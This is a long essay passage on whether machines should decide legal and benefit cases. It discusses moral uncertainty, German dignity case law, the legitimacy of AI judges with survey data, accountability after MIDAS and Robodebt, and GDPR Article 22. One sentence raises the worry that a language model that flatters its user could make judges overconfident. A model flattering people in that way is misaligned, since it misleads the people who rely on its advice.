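| Detention | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |

Supervision has the highest expected value because it is nearly as good as the best option under each theory. A program that followed only the more likely theory would release the defendant.

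The calculation assumes that each theory measures how much better one option is than another, and that a point on one scale is worth the same as a point on the other. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold. If a point on the protection theory were worth five points on the liberty theory, detention would score highest, with 20 against 18.8 for supervision. If it were worth only a quarter of a point, release would score highest, with 6 against 5.5. A theory that only ranks the options provides no scores to multiply. A theory that absolutely forbids jailing unconvicted people might have an infinite score and outweigh every other theory, however little confidence the judge had in it. Cox says philosophers have no accepted solution to these problems, and she offers none.

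A spreadsheet could do the sum, so the objection to "just pick" is not an objection to machines as such. The hard part is supplying the numbers. A survey wouldn't provide them, because a finding that 60 per cent of the public favour liberty measures disagreement between people, not how confident anyone should be that they are right. A developer would also have to decide whether maximising expected value is the right response to uncertainty, which is disputed. A human judge has the same problems and is unlikely to do the arithmetic at all.

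Cox sees more promise in machines like Stuart Russell's, which start out unsure of their objective. If they ask people questions as cases arise, nobody has to settle everything in advance. She calls the amount that someone decides at once the "scope of choice", and compares a wide scope to following a set meal plan and a narrow one to ordering each dish separately. Drivers need a wide scope because they have no time to think on the road, so they should decide in advance not to swerve for squirrels. Courts often have time to think, and part of their job is to work through hard cases as they come.

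She also suggests that judges could use language models to test their moral views, by asking for objections or for cases where two of their principles conflict. She worries that a model that flatters its user could make an uncertain judge overconfident, and that judges who rely on these models may lose some of their skill.

A narrow scope of choice matters most when someone raises a consideration nobody had thought of. The woman in hospital might write that she didn't ask her sister to post the form because it described an illness she had kept from her family. Officials who had only ever asked how much effort claimants made might then realise that privacy should count too. A language model might also take privacy into account if its instructions allowed it to, but she would lose if the office had told it to consider only whether someone could have posted the form.

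## What does human dignity forbid a machine to decide?

Even if a program decided late benefit appeals more accurately than any official and explained every decision well, some people would object to letting it decide whether a sick woman had a good enough excuse for missing the deadline. They think nobody should be at the mercy of a calculation. Lawyers and philosophers usually put this objection in terms of human dignity.

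German constitutional law has the most developed account of dignity. Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution since 1949, begins, "Human dignity shall be inviolable." According to *Human dignity in German constitutional law* (2015), this right is absolute, so the state cannot weigh it against cost, speed or public safety as it can with most other rights. If a machine's decision violated dignity, no gain in accuracy could justify it, so German judges have good reason to be careful about what they call a violation.

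### From Kant to the object formula

In 1785 Immanuel Kant wrote that people must treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Because of the word "merely", a claimant may use the official who reads her letter as a means of getting her money, as long as she also respects him as a person with aims of his own. *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity* (Orwat, 2024) discusses philosophers who turn Kant's principle into a test of consent. Peter Schaber thinks people treat someone merely as a means if they treat her in a way she could not reasonably agree to. Christine Korsgaard's basic examples are coercion and deception, because the victim has no chance to choose the purpose she is serving. An office would fail this test if it lied to claimants about their deadline to save money, but it would probably pass if it published a fair deadline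 and had a program count the days.

The German lawyer Günter Dürig turned Kant's principle into a legal test in the mid-twentieth century. *Objektformel* (Bratiloveanu, 2014) explains that Dürig held that the state violates dignity when it reduces an actual human being to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. Lawyers call this the object formula. Dürig was writing soon after the Nazi period, and his examples of treating people as things included registering, brainwashing and expelling them.

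Taken literally, the formula would forbid most of what governments do, since taxpayers and defendants have to accept decisions they never agreed to. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court admitted in a 1970 case about secret telephone tapping that people are often objects of the law, and that this alone does not violate their dignity. The state violates dignity only if it also calls into question a person's status as a subject or shows arbitrary contempt for her. Because other controls existed, the court upheld the tapping even though the people affected were not told about it and could not challenge it in court. After that ruling, it is hard to argue that a program violates dignity simply by deciding something about a person without her agreement.

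### The census, the prisoner and the hijacked plane

In the 1960s, officials in Bavaria fined a woman 100 marks for refusing to answer a compulsory 60-question government survey that asked about her holidays, among other things. In its *Headnote to the Order of the First Senate of 16 July 1969* (1969), the Federal Constitutional Court said the state may not subject anyone to "compulsory registration and cataloguing of their entire personality", even in anonymous statistics. But it upheld the survey because holidays are part of a person's conduct in the outside world and the answers would be anonymous. The court took a similar view in its *Decision on the constitutionality of the 1983 Census Act*, though it required procedural safeguards.

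The state may therefore count people and sort them by particular facts, but may not compile a complete inventory of anyone. A program that reads a date and a hospital record is well within that limit. A program that tried to judge the claimant as a whole person would come closer to it, because it would need her medical history, her finances and details of her relationship with her sister. Orwat recognises that treating people as individuals requires more information about them, and that collecting this information can violate their right to control it. He suggests leaving people in control of their data and having human decision-makers ask for anything else they need.

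The second case concerned Detlev R., a Berlin police officer who dealt in drugs and was accused of murdering a customer who had threatened to report him. Murder of this kind carried an automatic life sentence. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 21 June 1977* (1977) upheld life imprisonment but required that prisoners keep a real chance of freedom. The court reasoned that the state would otherwise turn the offender into a mere object in the fight against crime.

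At the time, prisoners serving life could get out only through a pardon. Political bodies granted pardons at their own discretion, often without giving reasons, and no court could review a refusal. The judges held that this was not enough and that dignity required legislation to set out the conditions for release. This part of the ruling counts against the view that dignity always calls for more human discretion.

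The court did, however, want judges to have some discretion in sentencing. It accepted that a fixed penalty makes sentences more consistent, but allowed one this severe only because judges could still avoid a disproportionate result, for example by finding diminished responsibility or reading the definition of the crime narrowly. It also allowed the state to keep holding prisoners who remained dangerous, so a parole board could presumably consult a risk score. But a system that permanently settled a prisoner's fate at conviction, regardless of how he later changed, would treat him as an object.

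American constitutional law protects less of this discretion. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down an automatic death sentence for first-degree murder, partly because it took no account of the individual defendant. In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), the court refused to extend that principle to a mandatory life sentence without parole for possessing cocaine. An American judge must therefore be free to consider an adult defendant's circumstances before sentencing him to death, but a legislature can usually set his prison term by formula. For this reason, Judge Paul Cassell could not lawfully give Weldon Angelos a sentence below the mandatory minimum.

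After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane if the hijackers were about to use it as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* struck the law down. The judges reasoned that if innocent passengers were on board, the state would be killing them as a means of saving others. They held that a person's dignity doesn't depend on how long she has left to live, and so rejected the argument that the passengers were "doomed anyway". They also doubted that anyone on the ground could know what was happening in the cabin.

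Shooting the plane down would not violate the attackers' dignity if they were the only people on board. They chose to attack and could turn back at any time, so the state would be holding them responsible for their own actions.

This judgment forbids killing innocent people in order to save a larger number. Neither a program nor the minister, whom the law had trusted with the decision, could lawfully do that. The judges objected to the reason for the killing and did not consider whether a person or a computer had worked it out. The survey and life imprisonment cases also limit what the state may do to people, whoever or whatever makes the decision.

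### Worth, rank and procedure

People use "dignity" in at least three senses, and automated decisions threaten each differently. In German law it mainly means the intrinsic worth that every human being has equally and cannot lose. Tamez and Symons argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* that AI leaves this worth untouched. They are right in the sense that no software can make a claimant worth less, but, as they accept, people can still fail to respect her worth. The object formula tests for that failure.

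In an older sense, dignity is a rank, such as a bishop's or a judge's. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that modern human dignity grew out of this idea, as the law gradually gave everyone the high standing that once belonged to nobles. On this view, a benefits claimant is entitled to the kind of attention officials once reserved for a lord. An unsigned rejection with no telephone number might insult her even if it were correct. The insult would be worse if judges heard rich people's disputes while machines decided poor people's. If the same program decided everyone's appeals, including government ministers', it would be harder to say that anyone had been ranked too low.

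Tamez and Symons are more worried about the rank of judges. They think judges earn respect partly by giving reasons, so a judge who signed an output she could not explain would lose some of her standing. But that loss falls on the judge, and a claimant who has waited a year for an answer may not care about it. Tamez and Symons themselves accept that it can be good for some social roles to lose dignity.

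Officials can also show respect through procedure, by telling someone what they intend to do, giving reasons and letting her reply. Orwat reports that two German lawyers, Mario Martini and David Nink, think an automated decision by a public authority calls a person's status into question only if it harms her without giving her a proper way to defend herself. An office would meet this standard if it told the claimant that a program had decided her appeal, explained the main reasons if she asked, and reconsidered the decision in light of her account. With these safeguards, a machine could make the first decision in almost any case.

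Orwat doubts that such procedures work as well as they should. The claimant has to know that a program decided her case and justify her request for a person to review it. Someone who has just left hospital may give up, so the procedure may protect the dignity only of people with the energy to use it.

### Being judged as data

The philosophical argument against automated decisions is more demanding than Martini and Nink's. Commenting on European data protection law in 1997, Ulrich Dammann and Spiros Simitis warned that assessing someone only by computer, from stored data, would make her a mere object of computer operations. In *The Right to a Human in the Loop* (2017), Meg Leta Jones traces how this worry led European lawmakers to give people a right to human involvement in automated decisions. American lawmakers, she writes, tended to encourage full automation because they thought computers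 fairer and more objective than people. Both groups were responding to real abuses, which gave Europeans reason to fear being catalogued by the state and Americans reason to fear prejudiced officials.

In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The state must not treat a person as a mere object.
2. It does so if it judges her only by stored data, because the data leave out how she understands her own life and what she would say for herself.
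3. To treat her as a subject, whoever decides must grasp what the decision means for her life and take responsibility for it.
4. Software can do neither of these things.
5. A person must therefore make the decision.

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that someone must grasp what a decision means. She relies on recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect we owe people because they are people, as distinct from admiration for their achievements. When a judge sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for treatment that would save a patient, she thinks a person has to endorse the decision and feel its seriousness. An official who only passes on a program's answer does neither. Her objection would remain even if experts agreed with every answer. She limits it to serious decisions and thinks it is strongest where someone such as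 a doctor or judge already has duties to the person concerned.

She also believes handing these decisions to machines harms the people who used to make them. Applying a harsh law to an actual person makes a judge ask whether the law is right, and a society that no longer has to apply its own laws may stop asking. Cassell's example supports her, since a calculator would not have asked the president to shorten Angelos's sentence.

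It is less clear what the person subject to the decision gains. Suppose two women receive identical letters rejecting their appeals, one from an official who lay awake over the decision and the other from a program. If the first woman never learns that the official lost sleep, her life goes no better than the second woman's. Susienka could answer that disrespect can wrong people who never find out about it. A man whose wife secretly despises him has lost something even if she is always polite. But spouses owe each other affection, whereas a scrupulous official can treat claimants well without feeling anything for them.

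Susienka also objects to relying on statistics. She wants "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me", and says that probability tells us nothing about any individual case. That goes too far, since a patient deciding whether to have an operation would be foolish to ignore how similar patients did. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, whom Orwat discusses, has a more precise test. To treat someone as an individual, a decision-maker must give proper weight to the available evidence of how she has run her life, and must not belittle her ability to make her own choices.

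A system that rates a claimant as untrustworthy because many people in her postcode have lied would fail Eidelson's test, but a language model might pass if it processed her reasons for hiding her illness from her sister and gave weight to that choice.

People disagree about whether a language model can understand what hunger or shame means, but it plainly cannot take responsibility as an official can. Nobody can discipline it, and it will not remember the claimant with regret. A minister could take responsibility for all its decisions, but Susienka would object that nobody feels responsibility spread so thinly. A minister answerable for a million appeals will indeed not know what any one of them meant.

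Campaigners have made a similar argument about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, argued that death by algorithm treats the victim as an object, because nobody has considered whether that particular person should die. Critics such as the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher reply that these weapons violate their victims' dignity no more than conventional ones do. Nobody considers the individual soldier killed by a shell from 20 kilometres away either. The critics seem right that the argument would condemn much of ordinary warfare. A narrower version may hold, based on the German court's remark that hijackers could save themselves by turning back. People could not save themselves by surrendering to a weapon that could not recognise surrender.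 Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2026 they agreed to start drafting rules, but they still disagree about whether the rules should be binding.

### What constitutional courts have decided

No constitutional court appears to have held that dignity alone forbids a machine to decide. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2023) had an opportunity to do so when it ruled on laws that let police in Hesse and Hamburg search large collections of personal data with software. It said that when machines assess how dangerous someone is, they interfere particularly seriously with that person's control over their personal data. It allowed police to use self-learning systems only with special safeguards, because the results are so hard to check.

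However, the court treated the interference as a matter of degree. It would let police do more if the law limited the data, the methods or the crimes involved. Judges cannot reason this way about dignity, which nothing can outweigh, so the court evidently did not think that a machine's assessment of a person always violates it. GFF has two more complaints pending, against laws in Bavaria and Hesse.

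The Slovak Constitutional Court considered software that produced lists of taxpayers for officials to check. *The Slovak Constitutional Court on Risk Profiling and Automated Decision-Making* says the judges treated the automated assessment as an interference in itself, even if it did the taxpayer no harm. According to a summary from the University of Antwerp, the ruling also covers software that only assists officials, and requires the legislature to justify its use. The ruling gives people considerable protection, but the court based it on privacy and data protection.

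Colombia's constitutional court came closest to accepting the argument. In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (Corte Constitucional, 2024), a mother challenged the fees that a health insurer charged for her autistic son. The appeal judge had used ChatGPT in his ruling, according to a guide by the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), which administers the country's courts. The constitutional court found that the software had not replaced him, because he had consulted it only after reaching his decision. It concluded that judges may use AI if it does not substitute for human rationality and they accept duties of transparency, responsibility and privacy (Corte Constitucional, 2024). The court ordered its ruling to be sent to every court in Colombia.

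The Colombian principle reserves a judge's reasoning for a human being, but it concerns how judges work. It doesn't establish that a benefits office would turn a claimant into an object by letting a program decide her appeal. Signorato wants courts to go further, arguing in *A New Right in Criminal Procedure Implied by Human Dignity* that dignity gives defendants a right to a decision that is not automated. Several statutes already require human involvement, but *Right to a Human Decision?*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, notes that lawyers have no consistent account of which interest these statutes protect. Without one, it is hard to say how much a person has to do for a decision to count as human.

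### Files, posters and shame

Human officials also treat people as files. A caseworker with 40 appeals to decide by five o'clock may see only a date, a diagnosis and a box to tick. The commissioners who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act quite literally treated people as objects by sending them back to owners who held them as property.

Human contact did not protect the dignity of Anthony Tyrer, a schoolboy on the Isle of Man. When he was 15, a court sentenced him to three strokes of the birch for assault, and the authorities carried it out at a police station in front of his father and a doctor. Bratiloveanu describes how the European Court of Human Rights found in 1978 that the punishment treated him as an object in the hands of the state.

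Susienka can reply that those officials failed to show recognition respect, whereas software cannot show it at all. That is fair, but her argument then becomes that people are owed a decision from someone who pays attention to them, which an overworked official may not do. An office that let a program accept all the obviously good appeals could give its staff an extra half hour for the woman with the sister. On Susienka's own terms, that might show claimants more respect than having tired people decide everything.

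The vagueness of the object formula is a more serious problem. In 2004 the animal rights group PETA planned posters pairing photographs of concentration camp prisoners with pictures of farm animals. German courts banned the posters, but the Austrian Supreme Court allowed them, finding that they did not degrade the prisoners and helped keep the memory of the genocide alive. Even the German constitutional court doubted that the posters violated anyone's dignity, and upheld the ban on the narrower ground that they infringed survivors' personality rights. Courts that disagree about whether a poster degrades people are unlikely to agree about whether a language model treats a claimant as an object.

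A vague test can still have clear applications, such as the case of the passengers on the hijacked plane. Officials also apply "good cause", which is vague too. But a wrong answer about good cause affects one appeal, while a finding that automated decisions violate dignity would ban them however much good they did. A court should therefore want a clearer case before making that finding.

Some people would also rather deal with a machine. Suppose the claimant missed her deadline because of a miscarriage she has told nobody about, and the official who would read her letter lives in her street. In a 2014 experiment, Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk to a virtual interviewer. Those who believed only a computer ran it were less afraid to disclose personal things than those who believed a person controlled it. The experiment did not test how people feel about being judged by a machine,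 but shame can keep people from asking for help at all.

Susienka accepts that someone who has suffered from biased courts might prefer an AI judge, and she would not stop people from having one, but she worries about why they want it. She cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some of their legislators with AI. She thinks this support partly reflects people's loss of trust in one another, which more automation would worsen. That may be so, but the woman in the example trusts her neighbours about as much as most people do and just doesn't want one of them to know.

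Courts have sometimes refused to let people waive their own dignity. In 1995 France's highest administrative court held that a town could ban dwarf-throwing contests, although Manuel Wackenheim, whom customers threw, wanted to keep his job. If dignity worked like that in a benefits office, the claimant would have to tell her story to a neighbour for the sake of her own dignity. That hardly seems to treat her as someone able to run her own life, as Kant and Dürig wanted the state to do.

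But her choice has to be real. Orwat points out that consent means little if people don't understand what they are agreeing to or have no reasonable alternative. If the program takes a day and an official takes nine months, a woman who cannot pay her rent has not freely chosen the program. The office would have to offer her an official who could decide roughly as quickly, preferably one who lives in another town.

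## Does a decision's authority depend on who makes it?

Suppose a program rejects a claimant's appeal in a letter identical to the one a careful official would have written. She has no complaint about the reasons, but she may still feel that a program has no right to make a decision she must accept, and some lawyers agree with her.

A decision with authority binds even people who think it is wrong. If an official writes to a claimant refusing her money and her appeals fail, she has to go without it. She could ignore an identical letter from a retired judge who lived next door. The wording alone therefore cannot make the decision binding. Lawyers disagree about what else is needed and whether a machine can supply it.

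### Avery's hard problem

Avery calls this the "hard" problem of AI in law. He borrows the term from the philosopher David Chalmers, who used it for the question of why people have conscious experiences at all. Avery's "easy" problems include accuracy, bias, secrecy and privacy. They are difficult in practice, but he thinks we know what kind of solution they need. For example, a legislature can make a company disclose how its risk score works. The hard problem would remain even if a machine were accurate, fair and open.

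Reasonable measures of fairness conflict with one another, so it is odd to call bias easy. Avery concedes that fairness is contested but maintains that we can still say what success would require.

Avery imagines two identical apples to explain how identical texts might differ. One strikes you as food, but the other gives you no sense that you could eat it or that it is worth keeping. He suggests that an observer might reasonably conclude the second isn't an apple. Law similarly has what Donald Regan called a "halo", a felt claim to people's respect. If rulings written by machines had no halo, they might not be law in the full sense.

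A court's authority is like the value of money, which depends on people accepting it. A banknote is worthless once people stop accepting it, whereas an apple is still an apple even if the person holding it is too ill to want it. Similarly, a court whose rulings everyone ignored would hardly be a court. But people who had always used gold and silver learned to accept paper money, so people might learn to accept a machine's rulings too.

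### Judges who can be judged

Aristotle thought a good citizen should know both how to rule and how to be ruled. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, turn a similar idea into an objection to machine judges. They argue that anyone who exercises judgement in a democracy should be "vulnerable, reciprocally, to its processes and effects".

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the jury. A juror who convicts a man of theft could one day stand trial for theft herself, before a jury that includes him. Both can therefore see the verdict as something that citizens impose on themselves. A machine cannot go to prison, so it would judge people without being subject to the same judgment. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would keep people in some judging roles even if machines became better at them. They think the legal system will be ready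 for machine judges when machines can also be defendants.

Human judges, however, rarely face the risks of the people they judge. A judge with a good salary and a pension will probably never claim housing benefit or steal food. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that the same laws still apply to her, however unlikely she is to be judged under them. But some laws don't apply to the judge at all. An immigration judge who is a citizen can order a family's deportation but cannot be deported himself. If authority required role reversal, meaning that the judge could one day be in the position of the person judged, his orders would have none. Benefits officials come closer to meeting this requirement, because they could fall ill or lose their jobs and need benefits themselves.

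Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that human judges need role reversal but thinks it is a means to other ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve differently. One such end is presumably to stop people from imposing harsh rules they will never have to live under. A program has no interests of its own, but the ministers who commission it do, and they would have a reason to make it fair if it also decided their tax appeals.

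Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would not accept that substitute, because they value role reversal for its own sake, whether or not it makes decisions more accurate. Their view is most persuasive for juries, because ordinary citizens take turns serving on them. It is weaker for professional judges, who seldom change places with the people they judge.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that role reversal makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. A judge who thinks "that could have been me" may spare someone the full penalty. A program could let off one offender in 20 at random, but that would not be mercy. Telling a language model to spare people in desperate circumstances would come closer, though arguably that would just be a more generous rule. But people find it easiest to imagine themselves in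 the place of someone like them. The jurors who acquitted Emmett Till's killers probably found it easy to imagine themselves in the defendants' place.

### Reasons from one person to another

Bradley Wendel, who defends lawyers' fidelity to law, wants people to make legal decisions for a different reason. In a 2019 article that Avery quotes, he describes law as a means of giving "the types of reasons that human moral agents owe to one another". On this view, when the claimant asks why she lost, she is asking someone to account for what they have done to her, and a list of reasons from a program doesn't give her that.

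Frank Pasquale, another American law professor, defended "a rule of persons, not machines" in an article the same year. As Avery explains his view, due process requires both correct steps and a person who hears another and has to respond in good faith. Avery's own example is a woman who goes to court to contest a fine. A machine might take in her statement, apply the rules perfectly and send her a correct ruling. But at a hearing she is also promised that somebody will listen, explain what they made of her arguments, and take responsibility for the ruling.

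In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), Pasquale says that in all but the most trivial or routine cases, people should have a chance to explain themselves, a judgment by a human being, an explanation of that judgment, and an appeal. He relies partly on *Goss v. Lopez*, in which the US Supreme Court held that even a pupil facing a suspension of ten days or less must hear the charge and have a chance to tell his side. He also cites *Morgan v. United States*, which held that whoever hears a case must decide it. Under that principle, an office could not have staff interview claimants and then pass their notes to a program for a decision.

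Pasquale acknowledges that, as far as he can tell, no highest court has said whether a human being must do the hearing and explaining. He infers that one must because all the cases involved people dealing with people. That is weak evidence, because the judges in those cases had no machine to consider. His better argument is that officials have enormous power over claimants and owe them a decision-maker who can understand what losing a benefit is like. Whether a machine could understand that depends partly on whether it could be conscious.

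In *Generative Misinterpretation*, James Grimmelmann, Ben Sobel and David Stein argue that people generally treat a judge's opinion as legitimate because they think it results from principled work from the legal sources to a conclusion. A language model can produce equally persuasive text without that work, so persuasive text doesn't show that anyone has done it. They are right, but judges' opinions don't always show how the judges reached their decisions either, and litigants have to obey those decisions anyway.

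These arguments support requiring someone to take responsibility for the reasons, but not requiring the same person to write them. Judges already sign opinions that their clerks have drafted. An official gives a claimant the kind of answer that Wendel describes if she reads the program's letter, checks it against the file, agrees with it and is ready to defend it to the claimant, but not if she just clicks "approve" on 200 letters in a morning.

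### Authority from procedure

A legal positivist can say that the claimant must accept the program's letter, as she would an official's, because the law gave it the power to decide. She can ignore the retired judge next door, even if he is wiser than either, because he no longer holds office. On this view, who makes a decision matters only if the law makes it matter. A Massachusetts state senator once introduced a bill to regulate language models that was partly drafted by one. If the legislature had passed it, people in Massachusetts would have had to obey it.

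Avery replies that this settles only whether a machine's ruling is legally valid, while he is asking about the social practices, such as public argument, that make law legitimate in the eyes of the people it governs. He is right that validity is not enough, since the commissioners who sent people back to slavery had valid powers. But they were also human and could have given reasons in person, so a human decision-maker is not enough either.

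The positivist reply is stronger when the procedure is democratic. If an elected legislature openly lets a program decide late appeals, and can take the power back, then the claimant and her fellow citizens have had some say in who decides. They have no say in the wording of each letter, but they had none before the program either. The same defence would not justify a legislature that permanently handed all its lawmaking to a program, because citizens would then have nothing left to decide. The appeal to democracy is therefore a better argument against machine legislators than against a machine that applies the good-cause standard.

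### What people think of machine judges

Several researchers have measured perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide. Avery's *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* (2025) reports a survey and two experiments. In one experiment, people read about a court interpreting a law on the use of a public park. In one version the judges did all the work themselves, in another they used AI for research, and in a third AI did the research and wrote the opinion, which the court merely approved. The ruling was the same in all three versions.

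People gave the ruling the least moral authority when AI had written it. They also thought it was less able to influence moral beliefs and less connected to what society accepts. Using AI only for research lowered these ratings too, but by less. The second experiment, on statutes, produced the same ranking. The 2025 article concludes that "Law influenced by AI is not law as we know it." Avery was more cautious a year later, acknowledging that the studies were few, relied mainly on surveys and had modest samples.

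The experiment on rulings also does not show whether people objected to the machine or to judges approving opinions they had not written. A version in which a human clerk did the research and drafting would help separate the two.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, compared human and machine decision-makers. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 people, chosen to represent the US population, one of three stories about a man who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version. Either a person or an algorithm made the decision, with or without a hearing, and by a method that was either easy or impossible to follow. The stories described both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent.

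On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human one. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 and an understandable method by 0.31. In March 2021 Chen and colleagues repeated the bail story with 5,086 people and found a gap of 0.58. These were the average fairness ratings in that second experiment:

| | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
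| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

John's treatment seemed fairer when he could talk to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm, which is surprising if a hearing matters only because another person is listening. But an algorithm that held a hearing still seemed less fair than a judge who held none. The algorithm seemed roughly as fair as the judge only when it held a hearing and used an understandable method, and the judge did neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting" and suggest that machines might offer hearings more cheaply than courts can. That would help people who currently get no hearing. But if human judges also held hearings and used understandable methods, most of the gap in perceived fairness would return.

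The gap was not significantly larger for the manslaughter sentence than for the smudge on the camera lens, although only the sentence required moral judgement. The first experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference, but it does not support the idea that people object to machines mainly in moral cases.

Chen and colleagues also estimated what caused the gap in the bail story. People's belief that the algorithm was less accurate explained about 29 per cent of it, and their belief that it was less thorough explained 27 per cent. Doubts about whether the algorithm understood John's perspective explained 12 per cent, and doubts about whether he had been able to put his case explained only 2 per cent. These figures depend on strong assumptions that nobody can check. If they are roughly right, evidence that a machine is accurate could narrow the gap. But people had already read that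 the algorithm was very accurate, so telling them this may not be enough.

Both experiments took place before ChatGPT existed, and people might react differently to a language model that answered John's arguments.

*The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* reports a survey experiment with 2,246 people in Kenya, where courts have a backlog of about 500,000 cases. In one of its stories, a man rides a motorcycle taxi into a shopping mall to stop a violent attack, although a rule bans such taxis there to protect shoppers. A court then decides whether he broke the rule, guided by research from either a person or "a special computer program". Participants considered the ruling no less legitimate when a program had done the research.

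The Kenyan experiment seems to contradict Avery's finding that AI research alone lowers respect for a ruling. This may be because Avery compared judges who used AI research with judges who worked alone, while the Kenyan experiment compared them with judges who had a human research assistant. People may think less of any ruling that judges had help with. One experiment also asked about moral authority and the other about legitimacy. In both the Kenyan experiment and Avery's research-only version, a judge still made the decision, so neither result shows how people would react if no person did.

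Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) found that more than 60 per cent of the US federal judges who answered a survey had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, though only 22.4 per cent used one weekly or daily. Avery considers the objection that courts have adopted AI without measurable loss of public trust, and replies that it is early and that much of this use is hidden. If he is right about how people react, judges who disclose their use of AI will lose respect, which gives other judges a reason not to disclose theirs.

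### Belief and obedience

These experiments cannot settle whether machines have the right to decide, because people can be wrong about whether a decision is legitimate. Hundreds of thousands of Australians repaid Robodebt debts, many presumably because they wrongly believed the government was entitled to the money. People can also reject a legitimate decision, as many white southerners did in the 1950s when they denied that the US Supreme Court had any right to desegregate their schools.

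Avery sometimes blurs the distinction between whether law deserves authority and whether people think it does. He presents the hard problem as whether law made by machines deserves its authority, but defines legitimacy in terms of whether people perceive the law as fair and trust it. His experiments address the second question. If everyone came to respect machine rulings, the law would regain its perceived legitimacy, but Wendel and Pasquale would still say that no person had answered the claimant.

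Perceived legitimacy matters in practice because it can affect whether people obey a decision. The psychologist Tom Tyler, whose work Chen and colleagues cite, has argued that people obey the law partly because they think it is fair. A court can order a father to return his children every Sunday evening, but it cannot post a police officer at his door each week. If he thinks a machine ignored his side of the story, he may start bringing them back late. Chen and colleagues measured whether a procedure seemed fair, not whether anyone would disobey the decision, so their results don't show how much a half-point drop in perceived fairness would reduce obedience.

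People also learn from rulings what others accept. Avery cites research by Margaret Tankard and Betsy Levy Paluck, who found that the 2015 US Supreme Court ruling on same-sex marriage changed people's beliefs about social norms. Citizens might learn less about one another from a machine's ruling, even if it had the same legal effect.

### Who answers for a wrong decision

Michigan used an automated system called MIDAS to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* reports that it accused more than 40,000 people and demanded roughly five times what they had received, and that 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong. Nobody could discipline MIDAS or make it feel ashamed. Pasquale concludes that people must take responsibility for critical legal decisions.

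He also cites Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who warn about treating robots as legal persons. A company could use such robots as "liability shields", so that a robot is blamed for harm the company caused. Designers could make the robot look sorry, but it would lose nothing that mattered to it.

In the United States and England, people generally cannot sue a judge over a wrong ruling, but they can appeal to a higher court, which can correct it. A legislature could give people the same right to appeal a program's decisions, and a government can compensate people the program harms, as the Australian government has done. For an honest mistake in one case, a claimant may get as good a remedy from a well-run automated office as from a court.

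Misconduct is harder to deal with when a program makes the decisions. James Shull, the Virginia judge who tossed a coin, lost his job. A model that gives opposite answers to the same appeal on different days can't be dismissed, so responsibility has to fall on whoever decided to use it. The law could require a named official to approve each program, publish its test results, and answer publicly for its mistakes. That official must have the power to stop the program. Otherwise she, like a junior employee who has to sign its letters, may just take the blame for other people's decisions.

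Putting people in charge does not guarantee that anyone will be held accountable. Robodebt had ministers, managers and lawyers, yet the anti-corruption commission referred nobody for prosecution. But investigators could at least question them about what they had known. If a program wrongly rejects one woman because her sister could have posted the form, the office should reopen her case and pay her. If the program rejected everyone who mentioned a relative, she should also be able to find out who approved the program and whether they tested it on any cases like hers.

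## Which decisions do laws and courts reserve for people?

If a program rejects a woman's late benefit appeal, she may already have a legal right to put her case to a person, depending on where she lives. *The right to human decision* sorts the rights that governments have proposed into three forms. The weakest lets her challenge the program's decision before a human reviewer, who has the final say. A stronger form lets her opt out and have an official decide instead. The strongest excludes machines from certain decisions altogether.

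Barring automated decisions protects even claimants who are too ill to challenge a decision or opt out, but it also prevents people who need an answer by tomorrow from choosing an automated one.

### From a French law to Article 22

In 1978 France banned courts from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. Officials and companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. Shany's *From digital rights to international human rights* describes how a version of this law became part of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive and then Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016.

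Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The 1995 directive covered only programs that evaluated personal qualities, such as someone's reliability or performance at work. Article 22 has no such limit, so its wording seems to cover even a program that counts days and rejects late appeals.

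Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an organisation may use a fully automated decision if it needs one to make or carry out a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't specifically require human review to be one of them. An organisation may base automated decisions on sensitive information, such as health records, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

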